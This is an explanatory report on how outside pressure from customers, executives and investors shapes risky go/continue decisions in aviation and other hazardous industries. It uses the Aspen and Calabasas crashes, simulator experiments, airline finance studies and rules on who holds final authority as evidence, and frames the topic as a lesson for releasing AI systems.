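# How customers, executives and outside parties influence risky decisions in safety-critical industries, and what this means for releasing AI systems

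## What the problem is, and how it contributed to a jet crash at Aspen

In aviation, shipping, offshore drilling, spaceflight and medicine, somebody has to decide whether a hazardous operation starts, continues or stops. Other people nearly always have a stake in that decision. Customers have paid for the operation, executives have promised it, passengers are waiting for it, and officials may have announced it. They can influence the decision without having authority over it, and sometimes without meaning to. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied how this happens, and several industries have rules to limit it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar decision whenever they consider releasing an advanced system, while customers, investors, rivals and governments press them to hurry or to hold back.

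A chartered business jet crashed at Aspen, Colorado, on 29 March 2001, killing all 18 people on board: 15 passengers, two pilots and a flight attendant. The crash is unusually well documented. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the flight from radar data, interviews and the cockpit voice recorder.

### From Los Angeles to Aspen

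The aircraft was a Gulfstream III operated by the charter company Avjet. A customer had hired it to take himself and 14 others from Los Angeles to a party he was hosting in Aspen that evening. Aspen's airport is at 7,815 feet, with high terrain on every side. A local noise rule barred older, louder jets, including the Gulfstream III, from landing more than 30 minutes after sunset. That day, the curfew began at 18:58 Aspen time.

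The crew brought the jet to Los Angeles at about 15:49, before any of the passengers had arrived. At around 16:30 Avjet telephoned the customer's business assistant and said the latest possible departure was 16:55. The assistant found most of the party in the airport car park, but two people, including the customer, were still missing. Avjet's scheduler warned that unless they came soon, the flight would have to go to Rifle, another Colorado airport, which the crew had filed as their alternate.

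Meanwhile, one of the pilots mentioned to passengers that the curfew might rule out a landing at Aspen. The customer heard about this and told his assistant to call Avjet with a message telling the pilot to "keep his comments to himself". The assistant said the customer became "irate" when he learned that the flight might divert. Through the assistant, he informed Avjet that he would accept no other destination, and that he had landed at Aspen after dark in the past and meant to do so this time too.

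The jet took off at 17:11, 41 minutes late. The crew could expect to reach Aspen at 18:46, twelve minutes before the curfew, with time for only one approach. At about 18:30 the captain spoke to Avjet's scheduler. According to the scheduler, the captain said it was important to land at Aspen because "the customer spent a substantial amount of money on dinner."

At that stage the captain still planned to divert if they couldn't land. He told the first officer that they would try the approach once and then go to Rifle, where the sky was clear. But he expected to see the airport and land by eye, so he skipped the briefing that the company's manual required on the instrument approach and the procedure for abandoning it.

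At 18:44 the crew heard that a Challenger business jet ahead of them wanted another approach. "I hope he's doing practice approaches," the first officer said. The controller told them that the Challenger had missed its approach, meaning it had given up a landing attempt and climbed away. Three minutes later a Cessna Citation reported the airport in sight, and then landed safely. At 18:53 a second Challenger missed its approach, and at 18:58 the first one missed again.

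Shortly before 18:54 the flight attendant had asked whether a male passenger could sit on the jump seat, the spare seat in the cockpit. He stayed there until the crash. The captain told him that the weather had worsened and other aircraft were not getting in, and the passenger answered "oh really". At 18:58 he asked "are we clear?" The captain said "not yet" and added that the aircraft in front hadn't made it either. The curfew was passing as they spoke. The voice recorder picked up no discussion between the pilots about turning away.

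Crews on this approach could not descend below 10,200 feet, 2,385 feet above the airport, unless they could see the runway, its lights or its markings. By 19:00:39 the jet was at 10,100 feet, and neither pilot had said that he saw any of these. The tower controller noticed that the aircraft was too low and asked whether the crew had the runway in sight. The first officer replied that they did. The NTSB concluded that they probably had not seen it, or had seen it only briefly, because the first officer kept saying that something was "to the right" while the airport was to the left. The captain extended the spoilers, wing panels that steepen a descent, probably to get beneath the snow showers. The flight manual prohibited using them with the landing gear down.

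The jet was 485 feet above the airfield when it reached the point where the captain had to see the runway or climb away. "Where's it at?" he asked. AIN's *Pressure on pilots a key factor in Aspen GIII crash* (2002) reports that Bill English, an NTSB investigator, considered this the captain's last chance to escape. About twenty seconds later, the jet hit sloping ground 2,400 feet short of the runway while banking steeply to the left.

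### What the investigators concluded

NTSB's *Gulfstream III, N303GA* gives the probable cause as the crew's descent below the minimum descent altitude without an appropriate visual reference for the runway. It mentions the charter customer only among the contributing factors, as one source of the pressure on the captain to land, along with the delayed departure and the night landing restriction. Darkness and weather, which hid the mountains from the crew, also contributed.

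The remaining factor was a failure by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Two days before the crash, the FAA issued a notice saying that "circling" was not authorised at Aspen at night. The FAA meant to close the instrument approach altogether after dark, but a pilot could read the notice as still allowing a straight-in landing. The first officer received the notice in his weather briefing, but Aspen's tower never did, so the controller cleared the jet for an approach that the FAA no longer allowed after 18:55.

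When the FAA opened the approach in 1988, it did not authorise it at night. It lifted this restriction in 1994 because user groups complained, and reinstated it in March 2001 after a flight inspection found unlighted terrain in conflict with the aircraft's manoeuvres. People who wanted easier access to Aspen had therefore got the rule itself changed more than six years before the accident, without any contact with this crew.

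The NTSB was cautious about how much the passengers influenced the crew. It said the customer's communications "most likely heightened the pressure on the flight crew", and that the presence of a man on the jump seat "most likely further heightened" it, especially if he was the customer. Nobody established who he was. According to AIN, Marion Blakey, the agency's chairman, told reporters that it "may very well have been" the customer and described this as a concern. The agency also said only that the pressure "probably" affected the pilots' conduct, because both had died and investigators could only infer why they carried on.

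The customer's messages went to Avjet's office, and an Avjet pilot told investigators that the company would not have pressured the captain to land. The best evidence that the customer's wishes reached the crew is the captain's remark about the dinner. Retellings have made the remark stronger. Bruce Landsberg, in *Landmark Accidents*, a column for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, wrote that the captain said the customer had pressured him, and judged that this pressure "contributed heavily". The NTSB account of the same conversation, which is safer to rely on, includes the cost of the dinner but no complaint about pressure.

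It is also hard to separate the customer's influence from the time pressure. A late departure and a curfew would have weighed on the crew however courteous the customer was. But there are two reasons not to blame time pressure alone. The customer's own lateness caused part of the delay. And by 18:58 the jet could no longer land legally, so the curfew poorly explains the final three minutes, although the captain had earlier rounded it to "about seven o'clock".

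The crew's working habits mattered too. In *Safety Recommendation* (2002), a letter to the FAA, the NTSB pointed out that the first officer made none of the required altitude calls and never challenged the captain. Federal rules did not require on-demand charter companies to run an approved training programme in crew coordination, and the NTSB asked the FAA to change that. If the two pilots had briefed the approach and called out their altitudes, they might have diverted to Rifle despite the pressure.

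Few accident reports mention this kind of pressure. Robert Breiling, an accident analyst, told AeroSafety World (2007), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, that it was "hard to prove", but he thought many reports implied it. Investigators found evidence of it at Aspen because the customer complained by telephone, through people who stayed on the ground and could later give interviews. A passenger who only looks at his watch leaves no such evidence, so official records probably undercount the problem. But inferring pressure from reports that don't mention it risks overcounting, since someone who expects to find pressure usually will.

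### The basic terms

An *operational decision* is a decision to start, continue, change or stop a hazardous operation. US aviation law has a similar term, "operational control", which eCFR's *General definitions*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, describes as authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight. The *go/no-go decision* is the operational decision whether to start at all. For the Aspen flight, it was made in Los Angeles and was defensible, because the forecast was acceptable and the arrival time was legal, if only just. The deaths resulted from a series of later decisions to continue, which a rule that protects only the decision to depart would not have covered.

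The *operator* is the person or company that carries out the operation and is accountable for its safety, here Avjet and its crew. After the crash, Avjet admitted liability, and a jury awarded $10.2 million to the families of three passengers, according to AIN's *Charter operator settles wrongful-death lawsuit* (2003). Avjet and the captain's heirs then settled for $11.7 million before the jury could consider punitive damages.

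An *outside party* is someone who wants something from the operation but does not carry it out, such as a customer, visitor, passenger, investor or official. An outside party may not be cautious even when it shares the danger. The customer at Aspen was on board and died with the others. Executives fit this definition only partly, because they belong to the operator. But an executive who wants a flight to leave can pressure the pilot much as a customer does, and has more power over the pilot's job.

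The *pilot in command* is the pilot responsible for a flight, and US regulations make that person the final authority over it. *Minimums* are limits fixed in advance below which an operation may not proceed. The 10,200 feet at Aspen was one, and a visibility of three miles was another. The controller had warned of two miles to the north, the direction from which the jet was coming. The official figure for the airport was ten miles, so the crew met the visibility minimum on paper, but the altitude minimum should have stopped them.

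*Production pressure* is any push to deliver on time, at lower cost or as promised that competes with safety. PSNet's *Production Pressures*, a commentary from a US government site on patient safety, describes "overt or covert pressures and incentives" to put output first. The pressure can be covert because no one has to give an order. The curfew, the late start and the dinner were all production pressure, though only one of them involved an angry man. The FAA's *Risk Management Handbook* (2022) lists deadlines and pressure from passengers as hazards, in the same checklist as fatigue, unfamiliar aircraft and bad weather.

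A *plan continuation error* occurs when people keep to their original plan despite signs that they should change it. The NTSB used this idea to explain the Aspen crew's behaviour. The pilots took encouragement from breaks in the cloud and from the one aircraft that had landed. They gave too little weight to the three missed approaches, the falling visibility and their own failure to find the runway.

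Research on earlier accidents had already described this pattern. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) examined 37 accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause. Tactical decision errors had contributed to 25 of them, and a common error was continuing in a "no go" situation. Orasanu and Martin proposed four reasons: the signs were ambiguous, the crew underestimated the risk, safety conflicted with other goals, or nobody thought through the consequences. An outsider's wishes contribute to the conflict between goals, and they have more influence when the signs are ambiguous. A pilot who diverts has to justify the decision to somebody, which is harder when one of the previous three aircraft managed to land.

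Orasanu and Martin acknowledge a gap in this evidence. They worked from accident reports, in which decisions had been judged errors after a bad outcome, so crews who made the same choice and landed safely do not appear. Even so, the errors do not seem confined to a few weak pilots. *Pressing the Approach*, an article on a NASA study of 19 accidents, concluded that almost any experienced pilot in the same position, knowing only what the crew knew at the time, would be vulnerable to similar errors.

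### Four ways an outsider can matter

It helps to separate what outsiders do, because a remedy for one kind of influence can leave the others untouched.

*Coercion*, the crudest kind of pressure, is threatening or imposing a loss on someone for refusing to break a safety rule. There is no record of a threat at Aspen. The captain, whom Avjet had hired five months earlier, may have drawn his own conclusions about what he could lose if a customer was unhappy, but nobody can know. The aviation consultant John Sheehan described a plainer case in AeroSafety World. A first officer at a company flight department cancelled a trip because a blizzard had closed the airport, and the captain and the department's manager agreed with him. A vice president was furious. Afterwards the first officer lost his job, the captain went two weeks without pay and the manager took early retirement. Pilots who hear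 that story learn that they too might be punished for cancelling a trip.

People can influence a risky decision without making threats, just by making a wish known. At Aspen, the customer wanted to get to a dinner party he was hosting. That wish was not improper, and a rule against threatening pilots would not have prohibited it. Such wishes influence decision-makers because they want to do their jobs well. FAA guidance that the NTSB cited in its analysis warns that pilots, particularly experienced ones, try to complete flights as planned, please passengers and keep to schedules. A considerate captain may be more susceptible to this pressure than a stubborn one.

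An outsider can also distract a crew. The passenger on the jump seat spoke only a few words, but the captain evidently felt obliged to give him a running account, and did so before the crew had briefed the approach. This was legal because the sterile cockpit rule, which bans non-essential talk in critical phases of flight, applied only below 10,000 feet. The NTSB treated the passenger mainly as a source of pressure, whereas Landsberg counted him as a distraction too. The evidence suggests the distraction was slight, since the crew made their worst errors when the passenger was saying almost nothing. A friendly visitor with no stake in the landing could have distracted them just as much.

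Outsiders can also influence a decision by withholding or supplying information. By telling the pilot to keep quiet, the customer tried to stop the conversation that prepares passengers for a diversion. He also mentioned that he had landed at Aspen at night before, which had no bearing on whether this crew could see the runway in this snow. Yet some of the most useful information that evening also came from outside the cockpit. Other crews reported that they could not get in, and a controller asked a pointed question about the runway. The notice that never reached Aspen's tower might have prevented the approach. Isolating decision-makers from everyone else would therefore remove the warnings along with the pressure. The aim should be to let through facts about the hazard and keep out reminders of what the decision-maker would lose by refusing.

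### What the company changed

Twelve days after the crash, Avjet's director of operations banned landings and take-offs between sunset and sunrise at the mountain airports of Aspen, Telluride and Eagle in Colorado and Hailey in Idaho. Crews that could not land by sunset had to divert. Passengers bound for these airports had to be told about the policy, and crews had to report any pressure from passengers to break it. In December 2001 the company reserved the jump seat for its own assigned crew members, its check pilots and FAA observers, and barred charter passengers from sitting there. It also extended its limits on cockpit conversation so that they began at 18,000 feet at high-altitude airports.

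The sunset rule would have changed the Aspen flight most. Sunset came at 18:28 and the planned flight time was 95 minutes, so a jet leaving Los Angeles at 17:11 could not have complied. Avjet would have known before take-off that the destination was Rifle. The company and the customer would have had their argument on the ground, and the captain would not have had to make the decision in the snow. In October 2001, an FAA office also barred crews from Avjet and eleven other jet operators from beginning the Aspen approach unless the reported cloud ceiling was at least 4,400 feet. The last ceiling reported before the crash was 2,500 feet.

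These measures address some kinds of influence better than others. The jump seat rule addresses passengers' effect on the crew's attention. Telling passengers about the policy beforehand informs them and somewhat reduces the pressure their wishes create. The duty to report pressure gives the captain support from the company, provided that the company is willing to listen. None of the rules removes the possible loss of business, because a disappointed customer can still hire another operator next time. The NTSB listed the changes but did not test whether they worked.

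Anyone organising a decision of this kind first needs to estimate how much outside pressure changes it, which a single accident cannot show. They then need to settle who makes the final decision, and which limits to fix before anyone has plans that depend on the outcome. After that, they need to decide how to handle customers, executives, visitors in the room and passengers, each of whom calls for a different approach. Releasing an advanced AI system involves the same tasks in the same order, but with more outsiders and far fewer agreed minimum standards.

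## Finding out how strongly outside pressure shifts a decision

An angry customer or an anxious executive makes it harder for the decision-maker to refuse. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much this could matter. Researchers have also tried to measure the effect by interviewing pilots, testing them in simulators and comparing companies' finances with their accident records.

### A simple model

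Suppose that completing an operation safely is worth B to the decision-maker, refusing it is worth nothing, and an accident causes a loss of L. If the chance of an accident is p, the average result of going ahead is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only if p is below B/(B + L). With B = 1 and L = 10,000, going ahead is worthwhile only if p is below about 1 in 10,000.

Refusing may also carry a penalty, C, such as losing the customer's future business. Going ahead safely then gains B and avoids C. If an accident would also lose the customer, the limit rises to (B + C)/(B + C + L). With C = 4, this is 5/10,005, or about 1 in 2,000, so the decision-maker accepts roughly five times as much risk as before.

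The penalty is tiny compared with the accident (4 against 10,000), but it has a large effect because B is even smaller. A small penalty can tip the decision because the customer's displeasure is certain, while a crash is very unlikely. People sometimes overlook this difference and dismiss outside pressure on the grounds that no pilot would risk death to please a customer.

The limit also depends on who suffers the loss. A pilot on board suffers all of it, while an insured executive on the ground may suffer much less. If the decision-maker bears only a tenth of L, the limits are ten times as high:

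| | Decision-maker bears all of L | Decision-maker bears a tenth of L |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for refusing | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Penalty of 4 for refusing | 1 in 2,001 | 1 in 201 |

The two effects multiply, so someone who faces the penalty and bears a tenth of the loss accepts about fifty times the original risk. Outsiders can also lower the limit by rewarding refusal, and a reward worth half of B would cut it to about 1 in 20,000.

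A fivefold rise in the limit can increase accidents by much less than fivefold, because most operations carry risks far below the limit. Imagine 1,000 planned flights, of which 990 carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 and ten, in bad weather, carry a risk of 1 in 4,000. The company cancels those ten without the penalty but flies them with it, which raises the expected number of accidents by about 25%. Average accident rates can therefore rise only slightly even when pressure has greatly changed the few close decisions.

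The model assumes that the decision-maker knows the risk, but in practice much of the harm from pressure may come from distorting their estimate of it. A hurried crew may not check the weather again, and someone who badly wants to go may sincerely believe that doubtful weather looks promising. A pilot who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 when it is 1 in 1,000 will accept ten times the intended risk, even though B, C and L are unchanged. Reducing the penalty for refusing would not help that pilot much. The model also cannot supply a value for C, which depends on what real people fear losing.

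### What pilots and doctors describe

Alaska has many small commercial operators and a high accident rate. Bearman, Paletz and colleagues (2009), in *Organizational pressures and mitigating strategies in small commercial aviation*, interviewed 28 pilots who had flown there. Each pilot described situations that had challenged their skills, and the researchers sorted the pressures in these stories into types. Some employers expected pilots, explicitly or implicitly, to fly in marginal conditions. Pilots also felt pressure because they knew the company needed the money and believed others were competing for their jobs. Some companies eased the pressure, and some pilots eased it themselves by managing their employer's expectations and bringing the conversation back to safety.

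A companion paper, *Situational pressures on aviation decision making*, covers circumstances that put pressure on a pilot regardless of what other people say, which came up in 67% of the interviews. In what the researchers call "goal seduction", something attractive draws the pilot on, such as rescuing people, meeting a partner or earning money. In "situation aversion", the safe choice is unpleasant because the pilot would be stuck somewhere with no lodging or no maintenance for the aircraft. In the model, having nowhere to sleep is part of C even though no person imposes it, and it is one of the cheaper parts to remove.

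The 67% does not estimate the share of flights that pressure affects. The interviewers asked for challenging stories, the pilots chose which ones to tell, and the sample leaves out every pilot who died after continuing a flight under pressure. The interviews are good evidence of what kinds of pressure exist, but with 28 pilots and no comparison group, they cannot show how often pressure changes a decision.

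Evidence from medicine has similar limits. The US Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation sponsored a survey of anaesthesia residents (doctors training in the specialty). Respondents described production pressure, much as practising anaesthesiologists in California had in an earlier survey. The residents' answers suggested that this pressure sometimes seriously compromised patients' safety. But few residents replied, and those who had felt the most pressure may have been the most likely to answer. The effect on patients' health remained unclear.

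### Experiments with pilots

In an experiment, the researcher decides who faces pressure, so a difference between the groups is easier to attribute to that pressure. Baron (2011), in *Pilot Weather Decision Making and the Influence of Passenger Pressure*, put private and other non-airline pilots in a flight simulator with a passenger. Some passengers urged the pilot to continue into worsening weather, others urged the pilot to divert, and a third group of pilots faced neither kind of persuasion. Pilots urged to continue flew further into the weather, and pilots urged to divert flew less far.

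The pilots did not realise how much the passenger had influenced them. If that holds outside the simulator, asking pilots whether they feel under pressure is a poor safeguard, because they can honestly say no and still be influenced. Experience did not consistently protect pilots either. Private pilots qualified to fly on instruments went further than both the novices and the most experienced professionals.

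*An analysis of a pilot's adherence to their personal weather minimums* describes a larger experiment with 112 instrument-rated pilots. Each pilot set personal weather limits, then flew a simulated approach with a passenger who was secretly working for the researchers, in weather deliberately made too bad for a safe landing. The results appear in Inner Airmanship's blog post *81% of ERAU pilots bust IFR minimums* (ERAU is Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, and IFR stands for instrument flight rules). The pilots descended below their own limit for cloud height in 96.4% of cases, by an average of 303 feet. Offering some of them an extra incentive to land, either $25 or a reward involving their peers, made no significant difference to how low they went.

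This result is weak evidence against the idea that any incentive will shift a decision. Twenty-five dollars is little compared with a job. Every pilot had a passenger on board, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the passenger's presence. The flights were also simulated, so no one could die. In the model, this means L is close to zero, so nearly everyone goes ahead and a penalty or reward can change few decisions. Operators should worry that nearly all the pilots who had named their own limits broke them, whether or not they were offered a reward.

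An earlier experiment for the FAA tested whether 60 private and other non-airline pilots would take off into simulated bad weather. The researchers varied the visibility, the cloud height and whether the pilot had a financial incentive. They found only a "statistical trend" for money to predict take-offs, meaning the result fell short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. They also gave the pilots ten personality tests with more than 500 questions in all, and none predicted who would take off. Operators therefore have little reason to think they can solve the problem by hiring for temperament.

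A later FAA review of research on weather decisions found "more modest support" for the influence of social and economic pressure than for several other factors, including the type of weather and the difficulty of interpreting uncertain forecasts. It found relatively strong support for the influence of mission goals, though this came from previously unpublished data. A pilot's reason for making the trip may therefore affect the decision more than what other people say about it on the day.

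Misjudgement may explain some of what looks like pressure. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) had pilots in a simulator meet bad weather either early or late in a flight. Those who met it early flew further into it and were more optimistic about it. The late group should have flown further if, as a common theory has it, pilots keep going because they don't want to waste the time and effort they have already spent.

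The experiments only partly agree. Baron's, in which a passenger says what he wants, comes closest to the situation at Aspen, and it found an effect in both directions. The two that offered money found little or no effect. Persuasion by a person in the next seat may work better than a small sum of money, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

### Profits, earnings targets and accidents

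Researchers can't stage crashes to measure the effect of pressure, but they can compare a company's finances with its safety record. Even outside parties as distant as investors and stock analysts may affect safety through their expectations, without knowing which flights or factory shifts they have altered.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Accidents are expensive and can lower profit, so using the previous year's margin reduces the risk of confusing cause and effect. Rose also accounted for the number and length of flights, foreign routes, the airline's experience and general improvements over time.

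An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate was imprecise and just missed statistical significance at the 5% level. It became larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so the link probably doesn't just reflect some airlines having managers who are good at both profit and safety.

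The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest. At the smaller airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin also went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, meaning hazardous events short of an accident, while higher profits at the largest airlines went with more reports. Airlines differ in how readily they report incidents, so these figures are less reliable than the accident counts. Rose suggested that the largest airlines might differ because they can raise money more easily or because the FAA supervises them more closely.

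However, low profit is only a rough stand-in for outside pressure, because an airline that is short of cash may cut its training budget without anyone pressing it to.

Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, used a closer measure of pressure: how near airlines were to their financial goals. According to BYU, the study covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting an aircraft. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that performance was above or below the target. The same pattern held for 5,829 incidents.

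This fits the model quite well. An airline far above its target has no need to cut corners, and one far below it cannot reach the target by cutting them. Near the target, one more completed flight or one postponed expense might make the difference, so refusing either is most likely to make the airline miss it. Madsen did not think that managers consciously decided to spend less on safety. The explanation is an inference, because Madsen compared company results with accident records and did not observe anyone making a decision.

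Madsen found that airlines doing very badly were safer than those near their targets, which is hard to reconcile with a linear link between profit and safety. Another analysis, *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA*, found some evidence that profitability affects accidents when it also accounted for how full the aircraft were, but no causal effect when it tested profitability and accidents alone. The link between airline profits and crashes is therefore unsettled, and an assessor should not assume that a profitable operator is safe.

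Workplace injuries are far more common than air crashes, so researchers have more data on them. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied US companies that met stock analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them by no more than two cents a share. Earlier research had shown that such companies often take special steps to reach the forecast. The study covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. About 1 in 24 employees suffered a reportable injury at the companies that only just reached their forecasts, compared with 1 in 27 at the others.

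In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about their own research, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12%. They also looked at how it arose. Among companies that just reached their forecasts, injuries were higher where employees produced more and where the company had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Companies do not publish their safety spending separately, so the second finding uses this broad category as a proxy.

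The effect was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each case, the company bears more of the loss from an injury or has someone watching for injuries. The model predicts this, since the limit falls as the decision-maker's share of L rises.

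Caskey and Ozel could not observe pressure directly. Some companies reach a forecast by luck, and others strain to reach it and still miss. Both would blur the comparison between companies that reached their forecasts and companies that missed, so the true effect may be larger. The study also measured injuries to workers, and a fall in a warehouse may have different causes from an explosion or a plane crash.

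Later research has mostly supported the finding. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 article in *Organization Science* that found injury rates 10% higher at companies under pressure from short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. It also describes a study of visits from headquarters, which found that workplaces executives could easily reach normally had fewer safety and other violations than harder-to-reach ones, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet an earnings forecast. This suggests that whether an executive's visit helps or harms depends on what the executive asks about.

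Outsiders who watch a company can also make it safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, and a stronger effect where internal controls or unions are weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting their results. So the harm in Caskey and Ozel's study probably comes from the narrow target rather than from outside attention itself.

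### Pressure that nobody applies

A helicopter crashed into a hillside at Calabasas, California, on 26 January 2020, killing the pilot and eight passengers. Island Express Helicopters was flying a regular client from Santa Ana to Camarillo under visual flight rules, which require the pilot to stay clear of cloud. The company was not approved to fly on instruments. At 09:44, with low cloud ahead and the ground rising, the pilot told a controller that he would climb above the cloud. The helicopter reached about 2,370 feet, just below the reported cloud top at 2,400 feet. The pilot lost sight of the ground, became disoriented and entered a steep left turn, and he told the controller that he was climbing when the helicopter was already falling.

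NTSB's *Rapid Descent Into Terrain* (2021) identifies the pilot's decision to continue into cloud as the probable cause and lists his "likely self-induced pressure" among the contributing factors. The investigators found no evidence that the company, Island Express, the charter broker or the client had pressured him. The broker's operations manager said that the client's side had never pushed for a flight that Island Express wanted to delay or cancel. In February 2019, the company had cancelled one of the client's flights because of weather.

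The investigators instead pointed to how much the pilot had to lose. The client almost always asked for him, trusted him to fly the client's children when the client was not aboard, and had become something like a friend. The broker used only Island Express for the client's local helicopter flights. The client could also have had a pilot removed from his list of approved pilots. There is no sign that the client ever threatened to do this, but a pilot would know about such a list without being threatened. In the model, this is a value of C that the pilot estimates for himself.

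Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman and a former airline pilot, wrote in a statement attached to the report that nobody had ever pressured him to complete a flight, but he had still felt pressure from within. He suggested that professional pilots should think of themselves as people who "are paid to say no when conditions warrant". That describes the job well, but it is difficult to check whether pilots' attitudes have changed.

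The company's risk form offered a more practical opportunity to prepare the pilot for bad weather. He filled it in about two hours before departure, and it put the flight in the low-risk category. By take-off, a form using the latest weather would have required him to consult the director of operations and name an alternative plan, but company guidance did not make clear whether he had to fill in a new one. The director had looked at the weather himself and would probably not have cancelled the flight. Even so, a pilot who has already chosen somewhere else to land has less to work out and explain if the cloud gets lower.

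Outsiders could also have made this flight safer. When the oil company Chevron had chartered the same helicopter from Island Express, it insisted on two pilots, but the client's flight had only one. Sumwalt thought a second pilot might have questioned the decision to enter the cloud.

The case for self-induced pressure is plausible but rests on little direct evidence. Island Express had removed the cockpit voice recorder when it refitted the cabin, as the rules allowed, so there is no recording of what anyone on board said. The report says only that there was "no evidence to suggest" outside pressure. NTSB's *Human Performance* (2021), a set of slides on the same crash, says "No pressure placed on pilot", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

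The pilot may also have been inclined to take risks anyway. One colleague had heard stories that he took chances, and said the pilot had once described descending through cloud over the sea when short of fuel. The colleague didn't know whether to believe it, and the others who knew the pilot's work praised his judgement. But the company flew with one pilot at a time, so his colleagues had rarely seen him make such decisions.

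The investigators added that the pilot's bias towards continuing grew stronger as he neared Camarillo. It is commonly thought that this bias grows near the destination, but pilots in a simulator study by Wiegmann and colleagues persisted longer when they met bad weather early in the flight.

### What an assessor can look for beforehand

The PAVE checklist in the FAA's *Risk Management Handbook* covers the pilot, aircraft, environment and external pressures. The last item's weakness is that it relies on pilots to notice when they are under pressure, which the pilots in Baron's experiment did not do.

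It is safer for someone else to ask questions about the facts. What will happen to the pilot, the company and the passengers if this trip ends somewhere else? Is there a hotel, and has anyone arranged a car? Can the customer drop this pilot or company, and how much of their income comes from that customer? The answers give a rough idea of C. The assessor also needs to know how much of the loss from an accident would fall on the person deciding, especially if that person will not be on board.

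If Madsen is right, an operator's riskiest period is when it is just short of a goal, and a healthy annual profit could hide this. An assessor might look more closely at decisions made near the end of a quarter or just before a promised delivery date, and at risk assessments completed early and not revised since.

The best evidence is the operator's past decisions. An assessor can check whether, in similar weather, the operator cancels as often for its most valued customer as for anyone else. If it cancels less often for that customer, something is shifting its decisions, whatever its staff say about pressure. A small operator may have too few bad-weather days for a reliable comparison. Even then, a long record with no cancellations should prompt questions, unless the weather has been unusually good.

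### The problem of hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. It makes pressure especially hard to judge, because someone wants nearly every operation to go ahead. Anchorage Daily News (2015) notes that accident reports contain signs of pressure, such as a pilot mentioning impatient passengers shortly before taking off into marginal weather and crashing. Passengers also grow impatient before flights that land safely, but investigators don't record those cases.

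The Calabasas report shows the difficulty. The pilot had flown the same client between the same two airports ten times in the previous year, including the day before the crash. He presumably valued the client's trust each time. The pressure may still have mattered on the eleventh flight, when the weather was bad, but the friendship alone cannot explain why that flight ended differently.

The NTSB also expressed more certainty about the pilot's bias in its conclusion than in its analysis. In the analysis, it wrote that the pilot "may have experienced" plan continuation bias. The statement of probable cause presents the bias as a fact, although it still describes the self-induced pressure as "likely". Someone who reads only the summary will be more certain than the investigators had reason to be.

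Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the pressure before anyone knows the outcome. An operator can get some of the same benefit by reviewing marginal flights that ended well alongside those that did not, and by withholding the outcome from reviewers until they have judged the decision. It can also have the decision-maker write down the expected risk, the alternatives and the consequences of refusing before the operation starts, so that later reviewers have evidence besides the outcome.

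## Settling who has the last word

An organisation under outside pressure can name one person whom outsiders may not overrule. Aviation, shipping and offshore drilling all do this by law, though they differ on how many people must agree and what happens after a refusal. People with the authority to stop do not always use it. The managers of the oil platforms next to Piper Alpha had it in 1988, as did the captain of the cargo ship El Faro in 2015, and all of them carried on.

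### What the laws provide

Under eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. In an emergency, the pilot may depart from any rule as far as the emergency requires, although the FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. The regulation does not mention customers or employers, but since the pilot's authority is final, a passenger who has paid for the whole aircraft has no more legal say over the landing than any other passenger.

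On scheduled airline flights, the captain and an aircraft dispatcher decide together whether to depart. The dispatcher is an airline employee on the ground who plans the flight and follows its progress. Both must sign a release before the flight leaves, and eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to sign "only if they both believe that the flight can be made with safety". The dispatcher may let a colleague sign the form but may not hand over the decision. A companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes the captain and dispatcher jointly responsible for planning and delaying the flight. If either thinks the flight cannot operate safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel it or change the plan. During the flight, the captain has "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft".

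AIN (2018) treats this shared duty as the main difference between airline captains and ships' masters, who have no such partner. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) instead protects masters by forbidding interference. Regulation 34-1 of its fifth chapter, quoted in shipinspection.eu's *SOLAS regulation V/34. 1 makes it illegal for a person to compromise*, covers the owner, the charterer (the customer hiring the ship), the operating company and "any other person". None of them may "prevent or restrict" a decision that the master, using professional judgement, considers necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment.

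The International Safety Management Code, a set of rules for shipping companies, also requires each company to state in its safety management system that the master has "overriding authority" over safety decisions and may ask the company for help. A master in a dispute can therefore cite the employer's written promise as well as international law.

Each US offshore installation must have one person who holds the *ultimate work authority*. The regulator introduced this requirement in 2013, as part of reforms after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill. Federal regulations (eCFR) require that everyone on the installation know who holds the authority, including when it passes to somebody else. In an emergency, the holder may take "the most effective action necessary in that individual's judgment".

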